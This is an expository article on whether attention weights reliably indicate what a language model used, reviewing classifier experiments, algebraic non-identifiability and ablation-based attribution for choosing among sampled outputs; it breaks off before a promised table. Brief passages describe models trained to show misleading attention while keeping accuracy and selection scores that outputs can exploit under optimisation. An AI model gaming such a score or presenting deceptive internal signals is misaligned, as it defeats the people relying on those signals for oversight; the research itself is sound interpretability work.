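# Whether attention scores can safely be used to choose among a language model's outputs

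## How attention works and how one output is picked from several

A common way to get better results from a language model is to generate several answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the best score. The score can come from outside the model, for instance from a second model that grades the answers, or from the calculations the model performed while writing. One of those calculations is attention, which sets how much each earlier piece of text feeds into the processing of the current one. The numbers it produces look a lot like a record of what the model was using at each moment.

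Suppose a model writes eight summaries of a news article. For each one, a program calculates the share of attention that went to the article rather than to the summary written so far, and it keeps the summary with the highest share. This is meant to favor summaries that stay close to the article, which may contain fewer invented details. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) implements a similar system, but it chooses among eight short continuations at a time rather than among finished summaries.

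Choosing the summary with the most attention on the article could go wrong in several ways. The attention might fall on punctuation, or on the right sentence, which the model then misstates. A summary that copies out a long irrelevant passage could score higher than a good short one. When Chuang and colleagues fitted a classifier to the readings of individual attention heads (the units that compute attention), more attention to the source in some heads lowered the predicted chance that the text was accurate.

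### From tokens to attention weights

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the current position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Most current models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. The other steps in a transformer layer process each token separately, so an earlier token can affect a later one inside the network only through attention.

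Each layer contains several attention heads, which run the same calculation in parallel with different learned numbers. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. Llama-2-7B, the small open model in the *Lookback Lens* experiments, has 1,024 heads across all its layers. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. Loosely, the query encodes what would be useful at the current position, the key encodes what a token can be matched on, and the value is the content that the head passes along.

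The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point. This is the query-key score, and it is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The head then divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the query (by 8, for the 64-entry queries of the original transformer), because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave training with almost no gradient to follow. Next comes the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

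$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the scaled score for token $i$ and $w_i$ is its attention weight. Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results.

If an attention head attends to three earlier tokens with scaled query-key scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token has the largest weight, but if the three value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1, the second token contributes the longest vector to the head's output, with a length of about 0.49 compared with 0.07 for the first and 0.09 for the third.

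| Token | Scaled score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

The second token now contributes by far the most to the sum, and the first token contributes the least, even though it has two thirds of the weight. An attention weight is the share of a token's vector that the head adds to the sum, so the token's contribution also depends on the size of that vector.

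Real models show the same effect, mostly in a milder form. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured it in BERT, an early transformer for analysing text. For each head, they computed the length of the vector that each token supplies after the value step and the output matrix. These lengths typically differed from the head's average by about 22 percent, although in one head the longest was about thirteen times the shortest. The mismatch between weight and length was concentrated in punctuation and the special markers that separate passages, which received large weights but supplied short vectors and so added little. The rank correlation between weight and length was -0.69 for the separator marker and close to zero for ordinary tokens. A plausible reason is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so some tokens must receive weight even when none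 supplies anything useful.

A score for the eight summaries that adds up all the weight on the article counts the weight on its commas in full, even where the commas contribute almost nothing. A token with a small weight can also contribute a lot. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20, which adds twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector corrects for this but does not show what the model used, since two large contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may not use what is left.

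There is also the matter of getting from weights to a single number. When Llama-2-7B writes a 100-token summary of a 1,000-token article, its heads produce about 100 million weights on the article alone. Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026), in *VisConf*, who work with models that answer questions about images, take the simple route. They average over every head in every layer, and at each step of writing they compute

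$$v = \frac{A_{\text{image}}}{A_{\text{image}} + A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{generated}}}$$

where each $A$ is the total weight on that group of tokens. The mean of $v$ over the whole answer is its attention score. Chuang and colleagues keep the heads apart instead. They compute a similar ratio for each head, using the average weight per token so that a long article does not win by its length, and then learn how much each head should count from a calibration set, a collection of one to two thousand examples with labels for accuracy. That is more work, but there is a reason to do it. Averaging all the heads mixes those that retrieve relevant text with others whose weights fall on apparently unrelated words.

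### Sampling several outputs and keeping one

A model can give several answers to one prompt because it produces probabilities for the next token. Sampling means drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. One early difference between two runs can lead to quite different answers.

In best-of-N, the model samples N outputs, called candidates, and a program keeps the one with the highest selection score. Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *SCATR*, write this as

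$$y^* = \arg\max_{j=1,\ldots,N} f(y_j)$$

where $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the candidates and $f$ is the selection score. The "arg max" just means the candidate for which $f$ is largest. Nothing in the procedure says what $f$ should be, and most of the difficulty sits there. As *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out, drawing more samples makes it likelier that a correct answer is somewhere in the pool, but does not ensure that anyone picks it. The gap can be wide. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, Usman and colleagues found that a random answer from the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right 54 percent of the time, while at least one of 32 answers was right for 89 percent of the questions. (Some of that is luck, since many of the questions are multiple choice and 32 guesses will often include the right letter.)

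When answers are short and comparable, the usual way to choose one is a majority vote, which extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most frequent one. This doesn't work for summaries, because each one is worded differently. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tried to solve this by grouping candidates by meaning and returning the most central member of the largest group. Across three small models, voting raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 10 to 29 points, but on open-ended prompts the same method added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point quality scale. The gain was small because the candidates were too alike. On a typical open-ended prompt, nearly all of the 64 samples fell into one group.

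That finding limits every selection score, including attention, because no rule for choosing can help when the choices are the same. It may limit summaries somewhat less than it seems, because two summaries can share a gist, and so fall into the same group, while only one of them contains an invented figure. An accuracy score has to detect differences of that size.

A reward model, which is a second network trained to predict how good an answer is, can score free text, but it needs its own training data and has to be run on every candidate. Output probability requires almost no extra computation. It favours the candidate whose tokens the language model rated most likely, or uses a related measure of how concentrated the model's predictions were. However, models often assign high probability to wrong answers. Shyamal and colleagues compared several such measures and found that most picked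 little better than chance.

### Why use the model's internals, and what they cost

Internal signals could be a better guide than output probability for little extra computation, since the model already computes them and they require no second large model. The clearest timings are for hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers, rather than for attention. Shyamal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off internal activations, to predict from the final token's hidden state whether an answer was correct. On programming tasks, the probe took 0.15 to 0.20 milliseconds to produce a score, while a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters took 25 to 137 milliseconds. The probe also selected more accurately in seven of eight comparisons, but it had to be trained on labelled answers from each model.

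Attention weights are less convenient than hidden states because efficient software never stores them. A full set of weights grows with the square of the text's length, and moving it in and out of a chip's main memory is slow. *FlashAttention* (2022) avoids this by working through the text in blocks, adding each block's contribution to a running total and discarding the intermediate numbers. The output is exactly the same, but each token's final weight depends on a sum over all the tokens, so it is unknown until the last block, and by then the earlier scores have been discarded. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that code of this kind is the default in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models.

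Anyone who wants the weights must therefore recompute them or change the code. Blum and colleagues found that recomputing them reduced throughput by 19.9 percent with 16,000-token prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. A modified routine that saves only the weights above a threshold cut the loss to 5.2 percent. Usman and colleagues found that extraction added almost nothing to running time with 8 or 16 candidates, but 18.4 percent with 32. A score that relies on a single head needs even less computation. The safety filter for robots described in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) leaves the fast code unchanged and recomputes one small block of weights from one head in one layer. In all these cases, the extra computation is small compared with that needed to write eight summaries, so it is not a strong objection to attention scores.

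### Measuring how well a score ranks outputs

Researchers usually report the quality of such scores as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

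A score can have a high AUROC and still be useless for best-of-N. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC across all twenty answers is 0.9, because most correct answers belong to the easy question and most incorrect answers to the hard one. Within either question, the AUROC is 0.5 and the score gives no help in choosing an answer. Zhou and colleagues also tested measures based on output probability on five real models. Every measure separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. They did not test attention, but the same problem can arise with any score, so a high pooled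 AUROC for an attention score does not by itself show that the score can help choose among answers to the same question.

Even within a single question, AUROC averages over all pairs of correct and incorrect candidates, whereas best-of-N uses only the highest-scoring candidate. For example, a question might have five correct and five incorrect candidates, with one incorrect candidate scoring highest and the other four scoring below all the correct ones. The AUROC would be 0.8, but best-of-N would return a wrong answer.

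### What "safe" would mean

The safety of choosing outputs by an attention score depends on whether the score tracks causal influence, whether choosing by it improves the outputs, and whether it still measures the same thing once people select outputs, or train models, to score high.

Causal influence is how much the output, or its probability, changes when someone changes part of the input or the computation. Measuring it requires an experiment. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) remove pieces of the prompt (ablation) and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. A score is faithful if it is high for the pieces whose removal has a large effect. Attention weights are not necessarily faithful. A plain average of them over heads predicts the effects of removal fairly well in some models and badly in others.

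Even if an attention score faithfully measures how much the article influenced a summary, choosing by that score could still pick a bad summary, because the model may depend heavily on the article and still summarize it incorrectly. Attention might also be a poor measure of what caused the text and yet be higher, on average, in accurate summaries. That would be good enough for someone who only wants better summaries, but not for someone who wants to present the score as evidence that a summary is based on its source.

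An association that holds among ordinary outputs may weaken among outputs picked for an unusually high score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on human preferences, warns that when a reward model is flawed, sampling more outputs can make it easier to find ones that exploit the flaws. The same reasoning applies to an attention score. Training on the score increases this risk because it changes the model in whatever way raises the score. Usman and colleagues already suggest that future work try their selection score as a training reward.

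## Does changing attention weights change the output? Tests on text classifiers

An attention score is a doubtful guide to a model's output if the weights behind it could have been quite different without changing that output. Researchers can test this by overwriting a trained model's attention weights and checking whether its answer changes. The first prominent tests appeared in 2019 and used small models that sort texts into categories. The answer often hardly changed, and researchers disagreed about what that proved.

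*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the dispute concerns one simple design. A bidirectional LSTM, a kind of network that predates the transformer, reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and computes the weighted sum, which a final layer turns into a probability, such as the probability that a film review is positive. Each text has one set of weights, and the final layer receives only the weighted sum, so if attention weights explain any model's answers, they should explain this one's. But each hidden state also carries information from the surrounding words, so a large weight on "film" may be passing on information from the word "dreadful" next to it.

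### Shuffled and substituted weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models on film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge notes, as well as on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They first checked whether the words with large attention weights also mattered by two other measures. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a word's input changes very slightly, and leave-one-out measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they are unrelated.

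On IMDB, a set of film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on roughly 68 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. For newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, attention's correlation with the gradient was only 0.08 to 0.13. The gradient and leave-one-out generally agreed much better with each other than with attention.

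Jain and Wallace then replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. The correlation between attention and the gradient rose to about 0.65 on IMDB and to 0.81 on notes about anemia, which suggests that the LSTM's mixing of words caused much of the mismatch. They admitted that a long tail of irrelevant words might lower τ, and that neither comparison measure is a ground truth. Still, leave-one-out measures causal influence directly, if crudely, so its low correlation with attention is hard to dismiss.

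The next experiment kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights at random, 100 times for each text. The classifier gave one negative review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a large weight on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights typically moved that probability by 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, including some in which a single word had most of the weight. The clearest exception was the notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words nearly determine the diagnosis and taking weight off them changed the answer.

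Finally, Jain and Wallace searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals and left the answer almost unchanged. In simplified form, for a classifier, the search was

$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\alpha') - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

where $\alpha$ is the original set of weights, $\alpha'$ the substitute and $\hat{y}$ the predicted probability. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of shares are. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they have no words in common. For many texts the search got close to 0.69. In the negative review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting the words with large weights, as many papers did, tells a story about the model that the evidence does not support.

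### Why the answer barely moves

The arithmetic of the final layer explains a good deal of this. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that, because the weights add up to 1, the number that the classifier converts into a probability is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \,(W h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state of word $i$, and $W$ and $b$ are the final layer's learned numbers. The expression in brackets is the score the text would get if all the weight were on word $i$. The model's score is therefore a weighted average of single-word scores, and if nearly all of those already point to "negative", every possible average does too.

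Tutek and Šnajder found that this is roughly what happens. On AG News, where the task is to tell business articles from world news, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89. On SST, which contains sentences from film reviews, the figure was 0.71. The LSTM had spread the predicted sentiment across the hidden states for the whole sentence, including those for words that don't describe the film.

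Adding a penalty during training that keeps each hidden state close to the vector of its own word can make a classifier's output depend more on its attention weights. On SST, shuffling the ordinary model's weights lowered its F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100, by 5.0 points. With the penalty, shuffling lowered F1 by 18.0 points, while the unshuffled model lost less than one point. So how much a classifier's output depends on its attention weights is a result of how it was trained, not a fixed property of attention.

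Extra layers had the opposite effect. In a preliminary experiment on SST, shuffling the attention weights lowered the score by 5.0 points with one LSTM layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three. Language models have dozens of layers, so the trend suggests that larger models may not depend more closely on each weight. However, language models are not LSTMs, and Tutek and Šnajder called these results far from conclusive.

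### Removing weights from the top down

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test, asking only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, regardless of what information each state contains from its neighbors. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible answers. Some models attended only to words. Others attended to words and then to sentences, and for these the test covered only the sentence weights. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and reran the final layer.

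Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But it changed the model's decision for only about 9 to 14 percent of texts, even though the average text had between 4 and 16 sentences. Redundancy is probably part of the reason. A question about sport may mention sport several times, and any one mention may be enough for the model to classify it.

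They then removed items in order, starting with the largest weight, until the decision changed. If the weights rank importance well, the decision should change after few removals. They also removed items in order of the gradient, here the rate at which the decision score changes with each weight. In every model with an LSTM-like or convolutional encoder (a component that mixes neighboring words before attention), the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models that attended to individual words after a recurrent encoder, they often had to remove a surprisingly large fraction of the words before the decision changed. Without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better, which matches what Jain and Wallace saw when they removed the LSTM.

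The appendix reports that in 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the largest attention weight changed more decisions than removing the item the gradient ranked first. Attention was often better at identifying the single most important item, but it ranked the rest poorly. This is a problem for a score that adds up the weights on a whole article, because the sum depends on all the weights, not just the largest.

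### The reply: weights that a model would really compute

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the substituted weights. A model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights freely for each text, without computing them from the hidden states. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so their search could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one number, the predicted probability, which makes its success unsurprising. The weights it found may also be ones that no trained model would produce, in which case nobody would have mistaken them for an explanation.

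Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all by training the same classifiers with every word's weight fixed at the same value. F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts. They dropped both sets from the rest of the study, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This seems right, and it makes the shuffling results on those sets somewhat less convincing. But attention weights still can't be relied on as evidence in such cases, because a model that doesn't need attention still produces weights, and they look the same as those of a model that does.

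They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights were fairly stable on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights Jain and Wallace found for those patients were less remarkable than they had seemed.

The main experiment replaced free substitution with training. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model $a$ to give the same predictions as the original model $b$ with different attention weights, using the loss

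$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the gap between the two models' predictions, KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. The new model must compute its weights from the text using the same parameters for every review, so the weights cannot be tuned to each review individually. The results for the four remaining datasets are below.

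| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | F1, trained alternative | Distance of alternative from original (JSD, maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |

Alternatives therefore exist even under the stricter rule, and they are about as accurate as the originals. For a given distance between the weights, they changed the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's substitutes did, so the weights can't change as freely without affecting the predictions as the earlier search suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that their result should make people cautious about treating attention as the one true explanation of a prediction.

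Their case for attention relies more on another test, in which they imposed the weights from each LSTM on a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights mark the informative words, they should help this network too. On IMDB, its F1 was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, and only 0.700 with weights from a trained alternative. The pattern was similar on the diabetes notes and SST, but on the anemia notes the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

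Ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words, but good performance does not require it. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the 0.700 to mean that ordinary training finds weights with real information in them, which an adversary cannot easily fake. But the alternative model for IMDB, trained with the same λ, classified reviews as well as the original, with an F1 of 0.905, even though its weights fell on words that were of little use by themselves. Its hidden states had presumably moved the useful information to those words.

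Tutek and Šnajder suspected that the trained alternatives understate the problem, because a model that has to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, will probably pick up similar patterns in the data and end up with similar weights. But *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already noticed that Jain and Wallace's model for questions about CNN articles was hard to disturb by shuffling the weights. Alternatives may be unusually easy to find in two-way classification, where a whole text is reduced to one number.

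### One sufficient account or the only one

Much of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and the two claims are very different.

Attention is one sufficient account of an answer if these weights, applied to these hidden states, are enough to produce it. This is true of the classifiers by construction, because the final layer receives only the weighted sum. Attention would be the only account if no very different weights would have led to the same answer. Jain and Wallace's search disproves this for many texts, and the trained alternatives disprove it for models that compute their weights in the normal way. Jain and Wallace allowed that some people may be content with a sufficient account.

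The attention weights a model used while writing an output are a sufficient explanation of that output. Every candidate has such an explanation, so having one does not separate a good candidate from a bad one when outputs are ranked by attention. A selection score treats a candidate with 60 percent of its attention weight on the source as better grounded than one with 50 percent. That is justified only if the extra 10 points correspond to something in how the model produced the text.

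Attention weights that look reasonable to a person can still be a poor guide to which words influence the output. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), human judges called one model's attention weights sensible 93.3 percent of the time after training that targeted those weights directly. Yet checking the words from the largest weight down took about 17 tries on average to reach the most influential word, which was worse than checking them in random order. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) that developers can also deliberately train a model to have misleading weights while maintaining its accuracy.

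### The algebra, and an attempt to repair it

The experiments so far mostly concern LSTMs, but there is a mathematical version of the argument for transformers, which *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) introduced. Write the weights of one attention head at one position as a row of numbers $w$, and let $T$ be a matrix with one row per token, holding the vector that the token supplies. The head's output is $wT$. If there is a row of numbers $v$, not all zero, for which $vT = 0$, then

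$$(w + v)\,T = wT$$

and the head gives exactly the same output with different weights. The number of independent choices for $v$ is the number of tokens minus the rank of $T$, and the rank cannot exceed the number of entries in a value vector. For a head with 64-entry value vectors reading a 1,000-token article, that leaves at least 936 independent directions in which the weights can change with no effect. The new weights must still add up to 1, which removes at most one direction. They must also stay positive, but the softmax makes every weight positive to begin with, so a small enough step in any of the remaining directions is always possible.

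Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have the one-entry vectors 1, 0 and −1, weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an output of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Weights of 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 give 0.87 − 0.02 = 0.85, although the second token's weight has more than doubled.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, since algebra can produce weights that the head would never compute. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts an alternative only if the head could compute it from its queries and keys. With the keys fixed, a 64-entry query has only 64 numbers to vary, so it can produce only a small part of the possible weights for a 1,000-token text. The simple count of 936 directions is therefore an upper limit, most of which are unavailable to a real head.

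Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, go further and argue that the formal case against attention is wrong. They concede that raw weights are not unique, but propose splitting them into a part that affects the head's output and a part that cancels out. They keep only the first part, which they call efficient attention. Any two sets of weights that give the same head output then have the same efficient attention, which removes the ambiguity. They also claim to prove that efficient attention is always a proper set of shares, with no negative values, so it can be read like ordinary attention.

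That last proof fails. For the three tokens above, weighted 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, Naim and Asher's method gives 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. These shares add up to 1 and produce the right output of 0.85, but a share of −0.09 has no obvious meaning, and the second token gets a third of the total despite contributing nothing.

The rest of the argument is sound, but it shows only that efficient attention is unique for a given head output, not for a given answer. A classifier turns the head's output vector into one probability, and many different vectors give the same probability. Naim and Asher showed that replacing efficient attention with a very different version shifted the predictions, by average distances of 0.06 to 0.18 across four datasets. However, they used the same kind of small classifier as Wiegreffe and Pinter and did not test a transformer. An ordinary attention score uses raw weights,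 which they agree are ambiguous, so their repair would help only if the score used efficient attention instead.

### How much a token adds, and in which direction

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a less ambitious fix, which is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. In BERT, rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). BERT seems to play down common words mainly by shortening their vectors, which the weights alone don't show.

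Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a transformer that translates German into English, using sentences in which people had marked which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer, the alignment error was 29.8 percent when they picked the German word with the largest attention weight and 25.0 percent when they picked the one with the largest weighted vector. This improvement is useful, but the choice of layer mattered far more. Averaged over all layers, the errors were 68.5 and 60.4 percent. Agreement with human alignments is not the same as causal influence, although the two are probably close in translation.

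An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a token pushed the model toward its answer or away from it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested for this by removing the word or image region with the largest weight and checking whether the model became less confident in its original answer. If it became more confident, the item had been working against the answer, and it would be wrong to read the weight as support. Because removal can leave a strange input, they averaged over three ways of doing it: deleting the item, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a blank.

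Raw attention weights gave the wrong direction for 31 percent of examples on Yelp reviews, 28 percent on AG News and 40 percent on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images. Multiplying the weights by vector length did not reduce the errors. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut them to 2, 3 and 6 percent. The error rates tended to rise as Liu and colleagues added layers. Some of the models for image questions were transformers, so the problem is not limited to LSTMs.

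For summaries, this may be the most troubling result in the debate. Suppose an article reports that profits fell and a candidate summary says they rose. When generating "rose", the model might attend strongly to the sentence about profits, even though that sentence makes "rose" less likely. An attention score would count that weight in the summary's favor. The gradient could reveal the conflict, but computing it requires a backward pass through the model for every candidate, which uses up some of the computation saved by relying on attention.

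### What follows for choosing between outputs

If different weights can produce the same output, a difference in weights between two outputs need not reflect a difference in their causes. For example, an attention head with nothing useful to retrieve might put 0.8 of its weight on a comma, which is in the article for one candidate and in the summary written so far for another. Both commas have value vectors close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing in either case. But its share of attention on the article differs by 0.8 between the candidates, so a selection score that includes this head will rank the first higher. Averaging over many heads and tokens will smooth out such accidents if they are random, but not if one style of writing, such as long sentences full of commas, produces them more often than another.

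Some of these findings carry over to language models better than others. The algebra holds for any attention head that reads more tokens than its value vectors have dimensions. The mixing problem also carries over, because after a few transformer layers the vector at each position contains information from other tokens, much as in an LSTM. The numerical results carry over less well. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a large vocabulary, and these probabilities are much harder to preserve together than a single yes or no. The failed attempts on question answering also suggest that alternative weights become scarcer as outputs become richer. However, adding depth made LSTM classifiers less sensitive to their attention weights and made errors of direction more common.

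Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies more strongly to selection than it did to the original debate. A program that ranks candidates uses weights the model computed with the same parameters each time, and nobody has shuffled or replaced them. Selection depends on how those weights vary from one candidate to the next, which none of these experiments measured, because a classifier gives one answer per text. The experiments show that a higher weight doesn't prove a stronger cause, but they don't show whether higher weights go with better answers on average. They sometimes might, since ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words. Researchers can test causes in current language models more directly by deleting parts of the prompt and comparing the effects with the weights.

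## Do attention weights predict the effect of removing text? Tests on large language models

To measure how much part of a prompt influences an output, researchers delete that part and see how far the probability of the same output falls. They normally use log-probabilities, which add up from token to token. If a sentence in a summary has a probability of 0.02 given the full article and 0.005 without the third paragraph, the paragraph's causal influence on the sentence is the fall in log-probability, which is log 4, or about 1.39.

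Deletion tests check whether attention weights predict the effect of removing text, without altering the weights as the classifier experiments did. Accurate predictions would save computation, because each deletion requires another run of the model, while a single run provides the weights.

### Two ways to grade a score

An attribution score assigns a number to each source, meaning each sentence or token that could have influenced the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues grade such scores in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in log-probability after removing the k sources with the highest scores:

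$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X_{-k})$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the output and $X_{-k}$ is the prompt without those k sources. A larger drop means that the sources chosen using the score mattered more.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores, not just the highest. Researchers delete many random sets of sources. For each set, they add up the scores of the remaining sources and use the total to predict how probable the output still is. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. It is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

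Suppose three sentences have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Removing each in turn leaves totals of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. If the output's actual probabilities after these removals are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.25, the scores rank the first removal correctly but swap the other two, so the LDS is 0.5.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compared three attribution methods on two sets of search questions. The method with the largest drop for its top source did not have the highest LDS. The LDS is more relevant than the drop to a selection score that adds up the weights on a whole article.

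### One coefficient per attention head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed AT2 (Attribution with Attention) to avoid averaging useful attention heads with irrelevant ones. When the small model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football game, one head had high weights on the three field-goal distances in the answer, but the average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

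AT2 keeps the heads apart. For each head, it adds up the weights on a source's tokens and averages the total over the tokens of the output. The score of source $i$ is then

$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h \, a_{h,i}$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the source and $\theta_h$ is a coefficient that stays the same for every text.

To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the model answer 2,000 training prompts. For each answer, they drew 32 random sets of sources to remove, giving each source an even chance of being included. For each set, they blocked all attention to the removed sources and recorded the new probability of the original answer. They started with equal coefficients, which amounts to plain averaging, and adjusted them to make the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded effects. The procedure takes about 64,000 runs of the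 model but is done only once. On a new text, AT2 multiplies the attention weights by the coefficients and adds the results, without removing any sources.

The tests compared AT2 with plain averaging, with the gradient and with per-example ablation, which fits a separate set of scores for each output using 32 to 256 new runs with text deleted. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarized news articles and answered questions from documents. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, wrote out its reasoning before answering, and its sources included that reasoning. AT2 beat averaging and the gradient on all three models and did about as well as per-example ablation, which needed at least 32 runs per output to match AT2. Plain averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 did about equally well whether its training prompts came from the same task or from a general collection.

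The researchers also tested AT2's scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two passages out of several. When they kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and asked the model again, its answers improved, and by more than when they chose the passages by average attention or by per-example ablation with 32 deletions.

AT2 adds up a separate score for each source, so it misses interactions between sources. Suppose two sentences in an article both report that profits fell. Deleting either one may change nothing, because the other remains, while deleting both makes the summary's claim much less probable. No pair of fixed scores can predict all three results when added together. Such cases are probably common in summarization, because articles repeat their main points.

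Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention shapes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model samples. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model has probably attended to text relevant to both. Suppose attention scores are used to choose between two summaries that are identical up to the word "profits", after which one continues with "rose" and the other with "fell". The model computed its attention weights before it sampled either word, so the weights at that step are the same for both summaries. An attention score can therefore separate the true summary from the false one only through the weights at later tokens.

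### How large the gap is

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to four models that reason about images. The researchers divided each image into regions, such as objects or pieces of text. They then blocked random sets of regions and fitted one coefficient per head. The table gives the range of the four models' average results on mathematics, science, documents, code and general questions.

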